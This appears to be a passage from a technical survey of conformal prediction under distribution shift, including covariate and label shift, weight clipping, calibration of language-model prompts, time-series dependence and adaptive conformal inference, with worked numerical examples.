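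Usually the weights have to be estimated from data, commonly by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from unlabelled deployment inputs. If $\hat p(x)$ is the classifier's probability that $x$ came from deployment, the odds $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$ estimate the likelihood ratio up to a constant. This worked well in the wing-noise experiment, where average coverage was 91.0% with both logistic regression and random forests. But each input had only five features, and the artificial shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The random forest sometimes assigned probability 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

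When the probability is near 1, a small error in it changes the odds a lot. If the true probability is 0.98, the correct weight is 49, but a classifier that estimates 0.99 gives a weight of 99. In the formal version of this problem in *KMM-CP* (2026), a small error in the classifier's probabilities does not limit the error in the weights where calibration data are scarce. High accuracy at telling the two datasets apart is therefore not evidence that the weights are good.

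For estimated weights $\hat w$, Lei and Candès prove that

$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{X\sim P_X}\big|\hat w(X)-w(X)\big|.$$

If $\hat w$ averages to one over the calibration distribution, the subtracted term is the total variation distance between the true distribution of deployment inputs and the one implied by the estimated weights. Suppose the hospital thinks 40% of its images will come from the new scanner, when the true share is 50%. Its weights are 0.75 and 2 instead of 0.625 and 2.5, the subtracted term is 0.1, and the guarantee drops from 90% to 80%. The actual loss of coverage is likely to be smaller, about 2.5 points if coverage differs by 25 points between the scanners. But the hospital needs the true weights to compute either the subtracted term or the actual loss.

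Without a limit on the estimation error, the finite-sample guarantee becomes asymptotic, with coverage approaching $1-\alpha$ as the data grow and the error in the weights shrinks. For numerical answers, Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, prove that this is unavoidable in general. A method that knows neither the shift nor the conditional distribution of outcomes can have finite-sample coverage only if its sets are infinitely large with high probability. When inputs are continuous, this is because the deployment inputs might all come from a finely scattered set that the calibration data almost never hit. Finite samples of inputs from the two settings could still look alike, and the outcomes on that set could be anything.

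Lei and Candès use a score that measures how far the outcome lies outside an interval between two estimated quantiles, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles given the input. The resulting method is doubly robust, meaning that under some regularity conditions its coverage approaches the target level in large samples if either the estimated weights or the estimated quantiles converge to the truth. Accurate weights make coverage approximately correct even when the quantiles are badly wrong. If the quantiles are accurate, the interval already contains 90% of outcomes at every input, so the calibration adjustment is close to zero whatever the weights are.

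Yang and colleagues construct a threshold whose coverage error depends on the product of the two estimation errors. Ignoring constants, two errors of 0.1 would contribute about 0.01. Flexible machine-learning estimators often converge slowly, but the product of their errors can be negligible even when neither error is. Double robustness doesn't help when both estimates are poor, and it doesn't provide a measure of the remaining error in the sample at hand.

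One can keep a finite-sample guarantee by replacing the estimated weight with a range. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) uses lower and upper bounds on the likelihood ratio, so coverage depends on whether the true ratio lies between them rather than on the accuracy of any single estimate. The difficulty is then justifying the bounds, though for label shift one can obtain them from data.

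### A confidence region for label-shift weights

Label shift with $K$ classes involves only $K$ unknown weights, and a classifier's predictions can help estimate them. Suppose half the patients at the first hospital are ill, and a classifier flags 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. Under label shift, these two rates also hold at the second hospital. If the classifier flags 34% of patients there, the share who are ill, $\pi$, solves $0.9\pi+0.2(1-\pi)=0.34$, so $\pi=0.2$. The weights are therefore $0.2/0.5=0.4$ for ill patients and $0.8/0.5=1.6$ for healthy ones.

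This point estimate ignores sampling error. If the 34% comes from 200 patients, a 95% interval for the true rate of flags runs from about 27% to 41%. The share who are ill could then range from 10% to 30%, and their weight from 0.2 to 0.6. These ranges assume that the classifier's two error rates are known exactly, but in practice those are estimates too.

Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, construct prediction sets that account for all this uncertainty. Let $C_{ij}$ be the probability, in the original setting, that the classifier predicts label $i$ and the true label is $j$. Let $q_i$ be the probability that it predicts $i$ in the new setting. The vector of true weights $\omega$ satisfies $C\omega=q$. The method has three steps.

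1. Compute a confidence interval for every entry of $C$ and $q$, $K^2+K$ in total, with error probabilities that add up to $\delta$.
2. Keep every non-negative weight vector that is compatible with the intervals. If bars below and above mark their lower and upper ends, this region is
$$\Omega=\{\omega\ge 0:\ \overline C\,\omega\ge\underline q,\ \ \underline C\,\omega\le\overline q\}.$$
3. For each candidate label, use the highest threshold that any weight vector in the region would give.

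The true weights lie outside the region with probability at most $\delta$. If they lie inside, the threshold is at least as high as the one computed from the true weights, which fails to cover with probability at most $\alpha$. Coverage is therefore at least $1-\alpha-\delta$ in finite samples, even when the weights are unknown. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=1/5000$, the values Li and colleagues use, this lower bound is 89.98%.

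The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because label shift leaves only finitely many numbers to estimate. It requires label shift to hold exactly, the calibration cases to be independent draws from the original distribution, and the classifier's training data to be separate from the data used for the region and the threshold.

Li and colleagues simulated label shifts of different strengths on four text and image benchmarks, with 5,000 calibration cases and 1,000 repetitions per setting. On N24News, a collection of news articles with images, point estimates of the weights gave coverage below 90% under the most extreme shifts. Using the region instead kept coverage above 90%, with sets not much larger than those from the true weights. However, they approximated the highest threshold by trying 1,000 weight vectors sampled from the region. This can miss the maximum, so the theorem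 does not cover the small sets they report. They could compute the threshold exactly for a rectangular box around the region, but the resulting sets, which do have the guarantee, were considerably larger.

Another experiment used driving images from Singapore for calibration and images from Boston for testing. Even with the true label weights, coverage was below 90%, which suggests that more than the label frequencies had changed. The region-based sets kept coverage above the target, but only because their extra width happened to make up for the other changes. More data would shrink the region and remove this extra width, which could make coverage worse.

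### Limiting extreme weights

With many inputs, one can also restrict the likelihood ratio directly. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, learn a ratio that is never larger than a chosen cap $B$. Capping makes the threshold more stable but misrepresents the shift by

$$\Delta_B=\mathbb E_{X\sim P_X}\big[\max(w(X)-B,\,0)\big],$$

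and they raise the target coverage to compensate. For Pournaderi's rare subgroup, a cap of 5 in place of the true weight of 21 gives $\Delta_B\approx 0.0005\times16=0.008$. Aiming for 95.8% instead of 95% would make up for it, apart from estimation error. The user can estimate $\Delta_B$ from the learned weights, because the true weights average exactly one over the calibration distribution and the shortfall of the capped ones is the bias.

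The resulting guarantee holds in finite samples and for the particular calibration set in use, but only if the true ratio belongs to the class of functions from which the method learns. If it doesn't, coverage can fall short, and Wang and Goel say the user cannot estimate by how much. The theorem also requires a number of unlabelled inputs that grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error. Halving the tolerance takes 16 times as many inputs, and for a tolerance of one percentage point, $1/\epsilon^4$ is 100 million before any other factors are included.

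The method did better in practice than one would expect from these numbers. Wang and Goel tested it on identifying 182 species in wildlife camera photographs from locations absent from the calibration data. Over 30 trials with a coverage target of 80%, standard conformal prediction fell well short on average, while ordinary and capped weighting both came close. Coverage varied least with capped weights, but performance depended on the cap, with significant undercoverage at $B=40$ and $B=80$.

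### Weighting prompts for language models

Language model prompts are an especially hard case because estimating a likelihood ratio between two distributions of raw text is not feasible. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) first convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then train a classifier to distinguish the embeddings of calibration prompts from those of unlabelled prompts in the new domain, and use its odds as the weights, so that calibration prompts resembling the new domain count more.

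Because embeddings still have many dimensions, a new prompt's weight can be so much larger than the calibration weights that its prediction set contains every answer, as with the test point of weight 12. Lin and colleagues avoid this by replacing the test prompt's weight with the largest calibration weight, so all prompts in the new domain share one threshold. If the largest calibration weight in the earlier example were 2.5, the mass at infinity would fall from 0.107 to 0.024 and the threshold could be finite. The prediction sets still get larger when the calibration data are a poor match. At $\alpha=0.1$ they contain every answer once the effective sample size falls below nine, the same limit as for unweighted calibration.

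The experiments covered 16 open models answering multiple-choice questions with six options each. The questions came from 17 subjects, and each model was calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for 272 ordered pairs. With standard conformal prediction and a 90% target, several models had coverage below the target in more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised every model's median coverage and made severe shortfalls less common, while modestly enlarging the prediction sets. Coverage improved most where it had been worst, so the method did more than enlarge all sets by the same amount. But coverage remained below 90% for some pairs, and the main comparison included no baseline other than standard conformal prediction.

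The guarantee survives estimated weights only in a weak sense. The theorem allows any weights computed from the prompts without the new labels, provided the test weight is at least as large as every calibration weight. It then gives

$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[\pi_i\,d_i\big],$$

where $\pi_i$ is the normalized weight of calibration case $i$, and $d_i$ is the total variation distance, given the weights, between the joint distribution of all the scores and the distribution after case $i$ trades places with the test case. The form comes from Barber and colleagues, who use fixed weights for arbitrary data. Computing $d_i$ would require knowing how the scores behave in the new domain, and so labels from it. Lin and colleagues show that the loss is small if prompts with nearby embeddings have similar score distributions and most of the weight goes to prompts near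 the test prompt. They do not provide a way to check this without labels. A user of the method can expect better coverage than without weights, but cannot put a number on what is guaranteed.

### The open question for high-dimensional inputs

If the likelihood ratio is known, the main remaining problem is set size. In *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, Li (2026) derives, for every calibration sample size, the rule with the shortest expected sets among all rules valid for any data with the given weights. This rule requires the true conditional density of the outcomes. Using an estimated density makes the sets longer, by an amount Li bounds, but coverage still holds because weighted conformal prediction guarantees it with any score.

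Even when the weights are known, reweighting can leave little usable data if there are many inputs. If the inputs are independent and shift separately, their effects on the effective sample size multiply. For example, if a shift in one input reduces 100 cases to an effective 91, the same shift in each of 50 inputs divides the effective sample size by $1.1^{50}\approx117$, which turns 10,000 calibration cases into about 85. The loss may be much smaller in practice because real inputs are correlated and many are irrelevant to the score. Discarding irrelevant inputs is one reason to work with embeddings, but this requires the additional assumption that covariate shift holds for the embedding.

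No method yet combines finite-sample coverage with usefully small sets when the weights are unknown, the inputs are high-dimensional and the shift is otherwise unrestricted. Yang and colleagues proved that this is impossible for numerical answers, so progress depends on finding the right restriction on the shift. Assuming label shift is enough for a finite-sample guarantee, but that assumption already seems to fail between driving images from two cities. Assuming that the likelihood ratio belongs to a known class is more flexible, but the existing theorem requires very large samples, and its guarantee fails by an unknown amount if the class is wrong. For text and images, it remains open whether any restriction is both plausible and strong enough to work with a few thousand calibration cases.

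## Bounding the loss when the shift is unknown or the data are dependent

Often nobody can describe how the deployment data differ from the calibration data. The delivery company may know that traffic, prices and customers change from month to month without being able to write down a likelihood ratio for these changes. It might still be willing to assume that last week's parcels resemble today's more closely than last year's do. The method of Barber and colleagues uses this kind of assumption by giving more weight to the cases that the user trusts more, and a theorem bounds the loss of coverage for data with any joint distribution.

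### Fixed weights and the swap bound

Before seeing the data, the user picks a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case. The new case has weight 1. The normalized weights are

$$\tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_{j=1}^n w_j},\qquad \tilde w_{n+1}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^n w_j}.$$

The threshold is the smallest value $t$ for which the calibration scores at or below $t$ carry at least $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. As with likelihood-ratio weights, the new case's unknown score counts as infinite. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

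Let $S=(S_1,\dots,S_{n+1})$ be the list of scores in order, and let $S^i$ be the same list after the new case's score and the $i$-th score have traded places. The theorem gives

$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde w_i\,d_{TV}(S,S^i).$$

For exchangeable data every distance is zero, so the weights do not lower coverage, however badly the user chose them. Badly estimated likelihood-ratio weights, by contrast, can lower coverage even when there is no shift. When the data are not exchangeable, a calibration case adds much to the loss only if it has a large weight and swapping it with the test case would noticeably change the distribution of the list.

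Barber and colleagues' bound on the loss can be small even when the data as a whole are far from exchangeable. Suppose an outcome is 1 with probability $0.5+\epsilon$ on even days and $0.5-\epsilon$ on odd days, where $\epsilon$ is small. In a long record the alternation is easy to detect, and the total variation distance from any exchangeable distribution is close to 1. But swapping the outcomes of two days barely changes the distribution of the record, so the bound is $4\epsilon$.

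The proof extends the rank argument. It uses a random position $K$, independent of the data, with probabilities $\tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_{n+1}$. A position in a list is "strange" if its score lies above the weighted $1-\alpha$ quantile of that list.

(i) In any list, the strange positions hold at most $\alpha$ of the total weight.

(ii) If the prediction set misses the true answer, position $K$ is strange in the list $S^K$. That position now holds the new case's score, which exceeded a threshold computed with an infinite score in the last position. Filling in the real scores cannot raise the threshold, because no calibration case has more weight than the new case.

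(iii) The probability of a miss is therefore at most $\sum_i\tilde w_i\,\mathbb P(i\text{ is strange in }S^i)$. Replacing $S^i$ with $S$ changes each probability by at most $d_{TV}(S,S^i)$, and by (i) the weighted sum of the new probabilities is at most $\alpha$.

Line (iii) multiplies the probability of drawing position $i$ by the probability of an event in the data, which is correct only if the weights do not depend on the data. Suppose an analyst has 100 exchangeable calibration scores and gives weight 1 to the 50 smallest and 0 to the rest. With $\alpha=0.1$ the threshold is the 46th smallest score, so coverage is 46/101, or about 46%, even though every distance in the bound is zero. Trying several sets of weights and keeping the one with the narrowest intervals is a milder form of the same mistake. Barber and colleagues note that the theorem extends to weights that depend on the data,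 but the distances must then be conditional on the weights, and it is harder to argue that those distances are small.

### The trade-off under slow drift

If the cases are independent, $d_{TV}(S,S^i)$ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case. The factor of two arises because a swap changes two positions in the list.

Suppose the distribution drifts by at most $\epsilon$ per step, so that a case of age $a$ differs from the new case by at most $\epsilon a$, and let its weight be $\rho^a$ for some $\rho$ below 1. With a long history, the loss of coverage is at most

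$$\frac{\sum_{a\ge1}\rho^a\cdot2\epsilon a}{1+\sum_{a\ge1}\rho^a}=\frac{2\epsilon\rho/(1-\rho)^2}{1/(1-\rho)}=\frac{2\epsilon\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

(Barber and colleagues give the slightly looser bound $2\epsilon/(1-\rho)$.) For a drift of 0.001 per step and a target of 90%, the formula gives the following values. The rule of thumb used for likelihood-ratio weights gives an effective number of cases of $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$.

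| Decay $\rho$ | Effective number of cases | Largest loss (points) | Guaranteed coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 199 | 19.8 | 70.2 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 3.8 | 86.2 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 1.8 | 88.2, with unlimited sets |

Without any decay, 1,000 equally weighted cases would give a loss of 100 points, and hence no guarantee.

Faster decay reduces the loss but leaves less data for setting the threshold. In a long history, the new case's infinite score has about $1-\rho$ of the weight, and once this share exceeds $\alpha$, the prediction sets contain every answer. At $\rho=0.90$, this happens with any finite history, because the share is then more than 10%. It falls to 10% only in the limit of an infinite history, where the threshold would be the largest score. At $\rho=0.95$, the new case has about 5% of the weight, which leaves only about 5% for calibration scores above the threshold, barely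 more than the most recent case has alone.

The user has little room to make up for the loss by raising the target coverage, because finite sets need a target of at most $\rho$. The best coverage this formula can guarantee with finite sets is therefore $\rho-2\epsilon\rho/(1-\rho)$. For a drift of 0.001 per step, this reaches a maximum of about 91% near $\rho=0.955$, so no geometric decay can guarantee 95% coverage with finite sets using this formula.

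An abrupt change is easier to handle if it happened long enough ago. If the last change was $k$ steps ago and the data have been stable since, the loss is at most $\rho^k$. After 50 steps, this bound is 61 points at $\rho=0.99$ and 7.7 points at $\rho=0.95$.

Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. In one simulation, Barber and colleagues changed the coefficients of a linear model steadily over 2,000 steps and compared unweighted full conformal prediction with a weighted version using $\rho=0.99$. Average coverage was 83.8% without weights and 88.8% with them, against a target of 90%. Their settings imply a drift of about 0.0005 per step in total variation, for which the bound allows a loss of about 10 percentage points, compared with the 1.2 points the weighted method lost.

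The weights made the intervals 15% wider in this simulation. When Barber and colleagues also gave recent cases more weight in fitting the model, coverage was 90.7% and the intervals were narrower than without any weights, because the model had become more accurate. On the Australian electricity records, the two changes together raised average coverage from 85.2% to 89.3% and shortened the intervals by 7%. If the model treats cases differently by age, full conformal prediction has to swap the new case with a randomly drawn one before fitting. Split conformal prediction does not need this step, since its model is fitted to separate data.

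Weights can also depend on something other than age. To imitate an election night, Barber and colleagues predicted the change in Democratic votes between 2016 and 2020 for 1,957 US counties, using 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone for training and calibration. They gave more weight to counties with similar 2016 demographics, which they could treat as fixed because they predate the 2020 data. Coverage rose from 74.3% to 82.0%, and to 84.0% with a weighted model. This was still six points below the 90% target, and the 2016 figures would not have revealed the size of the shortfall.

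### Losses other than missed answers

The same argument works for conformal risk control. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, consider losses that lie between $A$ and $B$ and otherwise meet the earlier conditions. They keep the rule for choosing $\hat\lambda$, but replace the average calibration loss with a weighted average and $n$ with the sum of the weights. The expected loss on the new case is then at most

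$$\alpha+(B-A)\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde w_i\,d_{TV}(Z,Z^i),$$

where $Z$ is the sequence of examples and $Z^i$ the same sequence after the swap. For the tumour software, whose loss is the share of missed pixels, $B-A$ is 1. With a target of 10%, a drift of 0.001 per step and $\rho=0.95$, the expected share of missed pixels is at most 13.8%. If the loss were a cost of up to 50 units, the extra term would be 1.9 units instead of 0.038.

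Farinhas and colleagues also give a reason for geometric weights. They look for weights that keep the extra term small but are still spread over many cases, as measured by entropy. These weights fall exponentially with the distance $d_{TV}(Z,Z^i)$, so if the distance grows in proportion to a case's age, the weight shrinks by a constant factor with each step back in time. They add that the distances are usually unknown, so in practice the user guesses a decay rate.

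### Why dependence often does little harm

For time series, the swap bound can be useless even when coverage is close to its target. Suppose the scores are a model's errors in forecasting the temperature each hour, and successive errors are strongly correlated. Swapping the latest error with one from last month creates a visible jump at both positions. The distance $d_{TV}(S,S^i)$ may then be close to 1 for almost every $i$, even though the errors behave the same way this month as last month.

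Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, replace the swap with an operation that leaves most neighbours together. For example, deleting positions 3 to 7 from a list of ten scores leaves positions 1, 2, 8, 9, 10. Deleting positions 4 to 8 from the original list instead, then moving the later piece to the front, gives positions 9, 10, 1, 2, 3. Both results consist of a run of two consecutive scores followed by a run of three, but the first ends with the new case's score (position 10) and the second with an ordinary calibration score (position 3).

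The switch coefficient $\Psi_{k,\tau}$ is the total variation distance between two such lists when the deleted block has length $\tau$ and the second list ends with the $k$-th score. In a stationary series, all stretches of the same length have the same distribution, so the two lists can differ in distribution only because of dependence between the pieces on either side of the gap. If scores more than $\tau$ steps apart are nearly independent, the coefficient is small.

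Let $\bar\Psi_\tau$ be the average of the switch coefficients over all $k$. For a model trained on separate data that uses no past observations in its predictions, Barber and Pananjady prove that

$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\min_{\tau}\left\{\frac{\tau}{n+1}+\bar\Psi_\tau\right\}.$$

The fraction accounts for the deletion of $\tau$ scores. Removing them from a long list can move the ranks of the others by at most $\tau$ places, so it hardly changes the threshold. The deletion happens only in the proof, and the user runs ordinary split conformal prediction on all the data.

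A standard measure of dependence in a stationary series is the $\beta$-mixing coefficient $\beta(\tau)$, the largest total variation distance between the joint distribution of past and future separated by $\tau$ steps and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Each switch coefficient is at most $2\beta(\tau)$, so the loss of coverage is at most the smallest value of $\tau/(n+1)+2\beta(\tau)$ over $\tau$.

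Suppose the forecast errors are stationary and independent once 24 hours lie between them. With 1,000 calibration hours, setting $\tau=24$ gives a loss of at most $24/1001$, or 2.4 percentage points. An earlier result by Oliveira and colleagues (2024), as simplified by Barber and Pananjady, gives a bound of order $\sqrt{\tau/n}$, or about 15 points here before logarithmic factors. In simulations with moving-average noise, where each error shares random terms with the previous $t$ errors, the loss appeared to grow in proportion to $t/n$, consistent with the new bound.

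The bound is also close to the best possible for stationary series. Barber and Pananjady construct series whose loss is at least $(1-\alpha)/4$ times the bound. At $\alpha=0.1$ this is 22.5% of the bound, so a general theorem could improve on it by a factor of at most about 4.4. If no two scores are equal, an almost identical bound also limits how far dependence can raise coverage above the target.

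Forecasting models usually learn from the same series and use recent observations as inputs, and both add to the loss. A model trained on the months just before calibration fits the first calibration hours unusually well, so the proof also discards the first $\tau_*$ calibration scores. If the model uses the last $L$ observations and there are $n_1$ calibration points, the loss is at most the smallest value of

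$$2\big(\beta(\tau)+\beta(\tau_*)\big)+\frac{L+\tau+\alpha\tau_*}{n_1+1-L-\tau_*}.$$

If the observations themselves, and not only the errors, are independent once they are 24 hours apart, then with 1,000 calibration hours a model without memory loses at most 2.7 points, and a model that uses the last 24 hours as inputs loses at most 5.3.

These results explain why an unmodified method often works on dependent data, but they do not address every failure that matters to a forecaster. The coverage they bound is an average over possible histories. Correlated errors tend to produce runs of misses, so coverage in the hour after a large miss can be far below 90% even when the bound holds. The $\beta$-mixing version requires a stationary series, which rules out drift and random walks. For a series that drifts and has strong short-term dependence, the swap bound can be far too pessimistic and the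 mixing bound does not apply.

### Sets wide enough for every nearby distribution

The user can avoid choosing weights by stating how far the deployment distribution might lie from the calibration distribution and widening the sets to allow for the worst case. Barber and colleagues mention a method of this kind by Cauchois and colleagues (2020), which measures the distance by an $f$-divergence, such as total variation or the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

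The calculation is simplest for total variation distance. If the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution and the new case comes from another at most $\delta$ away, coverage falls by at most $\delta$, so aiming for $1-\alpha+\delta$ guarantees $1-\alpha$. For a single change of this kind, the swap bound is looser by a factor of almost two. Suppose the hospital expects the new scanner's share of its images to rise from 20% to at most 25%. The distance is at most 0.05, so the hospital aims for 95% coverage instead of 90%, and with 100 calibration cases the threshold moves from the 91st smallest score to the 96th. If the share could reach 40%, the distance could be 0.2 and the target would be 110%. The set would then have to contain every answer, although the true loss in this example was only 5 points.

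The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio under the new distribution. Sorting cases into covered and missed cannot increase it. If the divergence is at most $r$, the miss rates $p$ before the shift and $q$ after it therefore satisfy

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \le\ r.$$

For the rise from 20% to 40%, $r$ is about 0.105. Keeping $q$ at or below 10% requires $p$ to be about 1.6%, or a target of 98.4%. With 100 calibration cases, the threshold is the largest score, so the sets are wide but finite. Under the other distance, the same change in the mix of scanners makes them unlimited. A user who can specify only the size of the shift has no obvious reason to prefer one distance over the other.

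The harder problem is who sets the limit on the size of the shift. In the hospital, someone with the purchasing plan could put an upper limit on the share of new scanners, but that person knows what kind of shift to expect, and separate thresholds or likelihood-ratio weights would use that knowledge more efficiently. Robust sets are most attractive when the kind of shift is unknown, which is also when a limit on its size is hardest to defend. Past changes in the data give a reference point, but the next change may be larger. A limit generous enough to be safe can easily make the sets too large to be useful, because it allows for the most harmful shift of that size, and most shifts of that size do less damage.

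### One account of both kinds of weights

Fixed weights and likelihood-ratio weights enter the threshold in the same way but are justified differently. Likelihood-ratio weights correct for a shift the user can describe, while fixed weights limit the loss of coverage when the user can't describe the shift. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, derive both methods from one theorem.

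They start from the idea that a conformal method uses partial information about the data and assumes a probability for each way the full data could have produced it. In the proofs for the standard method and for likelihood-ratio weights, that information was the unordered collection of cases. With fixed weights, it is the ordered data as they would be if the new case swapped places with case $K$, and the method assumes that $K=k$ with probability $\tilde w_k$.

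The user assumes a conditional distribution $Q$ of the full data given the partial information. If $Q$ is correct, the probability of a miss is at most $\alpha$. If $Q$ is wrong, the probability exceeds $\alpha$ by at most the total variation distance between the true joint distribution of data and partial information and the closest joint distribution consistent with $Q$. This gives the bound that Lei and Candès had proved for estimated likelihood ratios, and the weighted sum of swap distances for fixed weights.

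The theorem also leads to results that neither approach had provided. Suppose the hospital uses likelihood-ratio weights, but its calibration data drifted while it was collecting them, so that independent case $i$ came from a distribution $F_i$ and the new case comes from $G$. Let $\bar F$ be the average of the $F_i$, and let $\bar w$ be the user's weight function scaled to average one under $\bar F$. Barber and Tibshirani show that coverage is at least

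$$1-\alpha-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left\{\mathbb E_{F_i}\!\left[\max\!\left(\frac{dG}{dF_i}-\bar w,\,0\right)\right]+d_{TV}(F_i,\bar F)\right\}.$$

One term measures how badly the weights describe the shift from each calibration distribution to deployment, and the other measures how much the calibration data varied among themselves. So even weights that correct accurately for the average shift can leave a loss if the data drifted a lot during collection.

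A natural next step would be to multiply the two kinds of weight, so that a recent case from the new scanner counts more than an old one. Barber and Tibshirani suggest combining them but leave open which settings would benefit. They also ask for robustness results for a more general method that weights every possible ordering of the data by its likelihood. The method's current guarantee assumes that the user knows the likelihood ratios between orderings exactly, but in some applications these ratios are unknown or would take too much computation.

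### A guarantee the user cannot compute

The swap bound holds for any data, but the user cannot evaluate it. Each distance $d_{TV}(S,S^i)$ compares two distributions of an entire list of scores, and the user has only one list, with its last entry missing. Once the true answer is known, the user can fill in that entry, but it is a single draw from the new case's distribution, which is far too little to estimate a distance.

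More calibration data does not solve this. Two companies could have identical histories, but at one, tomorrow's parcels will be like today's, while at the other a strike begins overnight. Any estimate of the loss computed today has the same distribution at both. An estimate large enough to be valid for the company with the strike is far too pessimistic for the other. Barber and colleagues leave open whether a procedure could determine from the available data if coverage is likely to hold. The example shows that such a procedure would need an assumption connecting the next case to the previous ones.

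Assuming smooth drift provides such a connection, but the user then has to know how fast the distribution drifts. At 0.001 per step, the miss rate could rise by as much as 10 percentage points from one block of 100 cases to the next. With a miss rate near 10%, the standard error of the difference between two such blocks is about 4 points, so a drift a third as fast could easily escape notice. Total variation also covers events other than misses, so a stable miss rate at one threshold does not show that the rest of the distribution is stable. Mixing coefficients are similarly difficult to estimate, because a single series contains few separate examples of how the past affects the future over long gaps.

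A user can still decide how much coverage they are willing to lose and work out how much drift that allows. With $\rho=0.95$ and a target of 90%, coverage is at least 85% if the cases are independent and the drift is at most 0.0013 per step. Data from before the prediction cannot confirm that these conditions hold. It remains open which weaker or more easily checked condition could replace them and still give a useful bound for the next case.

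## Recalibrating as outcomes arrive

The delivery company cannot predict whether a strike will begin overnight, but it will know the next day which parcels its intervals missed. If it sees every outcome soon after predicting it (many deployments do not), it can correct the threshold as it goes. The guarantee then limits the share of intervals that miss over a long sequence, rather than giving a probability for the next parcel. It holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, without any probability model.

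### The update and its error bound

The standard method is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It raises the threshold after a miss and lowers it after a hit. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the set in round $t$ misses the true answer and 0 otherwise, and let $\eta$ be a fixed step size. In the form that is easiest to analyse, the threshold $q_t$ follows the rule

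$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha).$$

Suppose that $\alpha=0.1$, the company's errors never exceed 20 hours, and the step is one hour. Each miss then widens the intervals by 54 minutes on each side, and each hit narrows them by 6 minutes on each side, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The proof needs scores between 0 and some maximum $B$, and it has two parts.

(i) The threshold always stays between $-\alpha\eta$ and $B+(1-\alpha)\eta$. Once it reaches $B$, the set contains every answer, so the next round is a hit and the threshold falls. Once it drops below 0, the set is empty, so the next round is a miss and the threshold rises.

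(ii) Adding up the updates from round 1 to round $T$ gives

$$q_{T+1}-q_1=\eta\sum_{t=1}^T(e_t-\alpha).$$

By (i), the left side is at most $B+\eta$ in absolute value. Dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$\left|\sum_{t=1}^T e_t-\alpha T\right|\ \le\ \frac{B+\eta}{\eta}.$$

For the company this bound is $21/1=21$, the same as for scores between 0 and 1 with a step of 0.05. After 1,000 parcels the number of misses is between 79 and 121, so coverage is within 2.1 percentage points of 90%. After 10,000 parcels it is within 0.21 points. The bound holds even if the model is useless or an opponent who knows the method chooses the outcomes. Because the sum can start at any round, the bound also applies to any 1,000 consecutive parcels. It is of little use for 50 parcels, where it allows up to 26 misses.

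Gibbs and Candès originally adjusted the nominal error rate instead of the threshold, then looked up the matching quantile of recent scores. With their step of 0.005 and a starting value of 0.1, the bound allows 181 excess misses, which after 1,000 rounds is a miss rate 18 percentage points above the target. Their results were much better than that. They forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks and showed four for which a fixed error rate clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On those four, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss.

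### What long-run coverage leaves out

The company could reach exactly 90% coverage without a model or any data by giving nine customers an interval containing every possible delivery time, giving the tenth an empty interval, and repeating. The long-run guarantee would hold on any sequence of deliveries, but customers would learn nothing from the intervals about when their orders would arrive.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use a construction of this kind to argue for a stricter measure. Training-conditional regret adds up the gap between actual and target coverage in each round, given the data already observed:

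$$\text{regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\,\Big|\,\mathbb P\big(Y_t\in C_t(X_t)\mid\text{past data}\big)-(1-\alpha)\Big|.$$

For the nine-and-one scheme, the gap is 10 points in nine rounds and 90 points in the tenth. The average absolute gap is 18 points, even though the signed gaps cancel exactly. But a small average absolute gap does imply that expected long-run coverage is close to its target. The measure is undefined for an arbitrary fixed sequence because it requires the data to have a probability distribution.

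Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step does a milder version of the same thing. For independent draws from one distribution, a fixed score and a rational $\alpha$, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that the threshold will, with probability one, give 0% coverage infinitely often and 100% coverage infinitely often. Chance runs of hits or misses are enough to cause this. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the correct threshold for 90% coverage is 0.9. With a step of 0.05, three misses in a row raise the threshold from 0.9 to 1.035, and the prediction set then contains every possible outcome.

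The swings are usually smaller. In this example, coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, however long the method runs. With a fixed threshold from 1,000 calibration scores, the standard deviation is 0.95 points.

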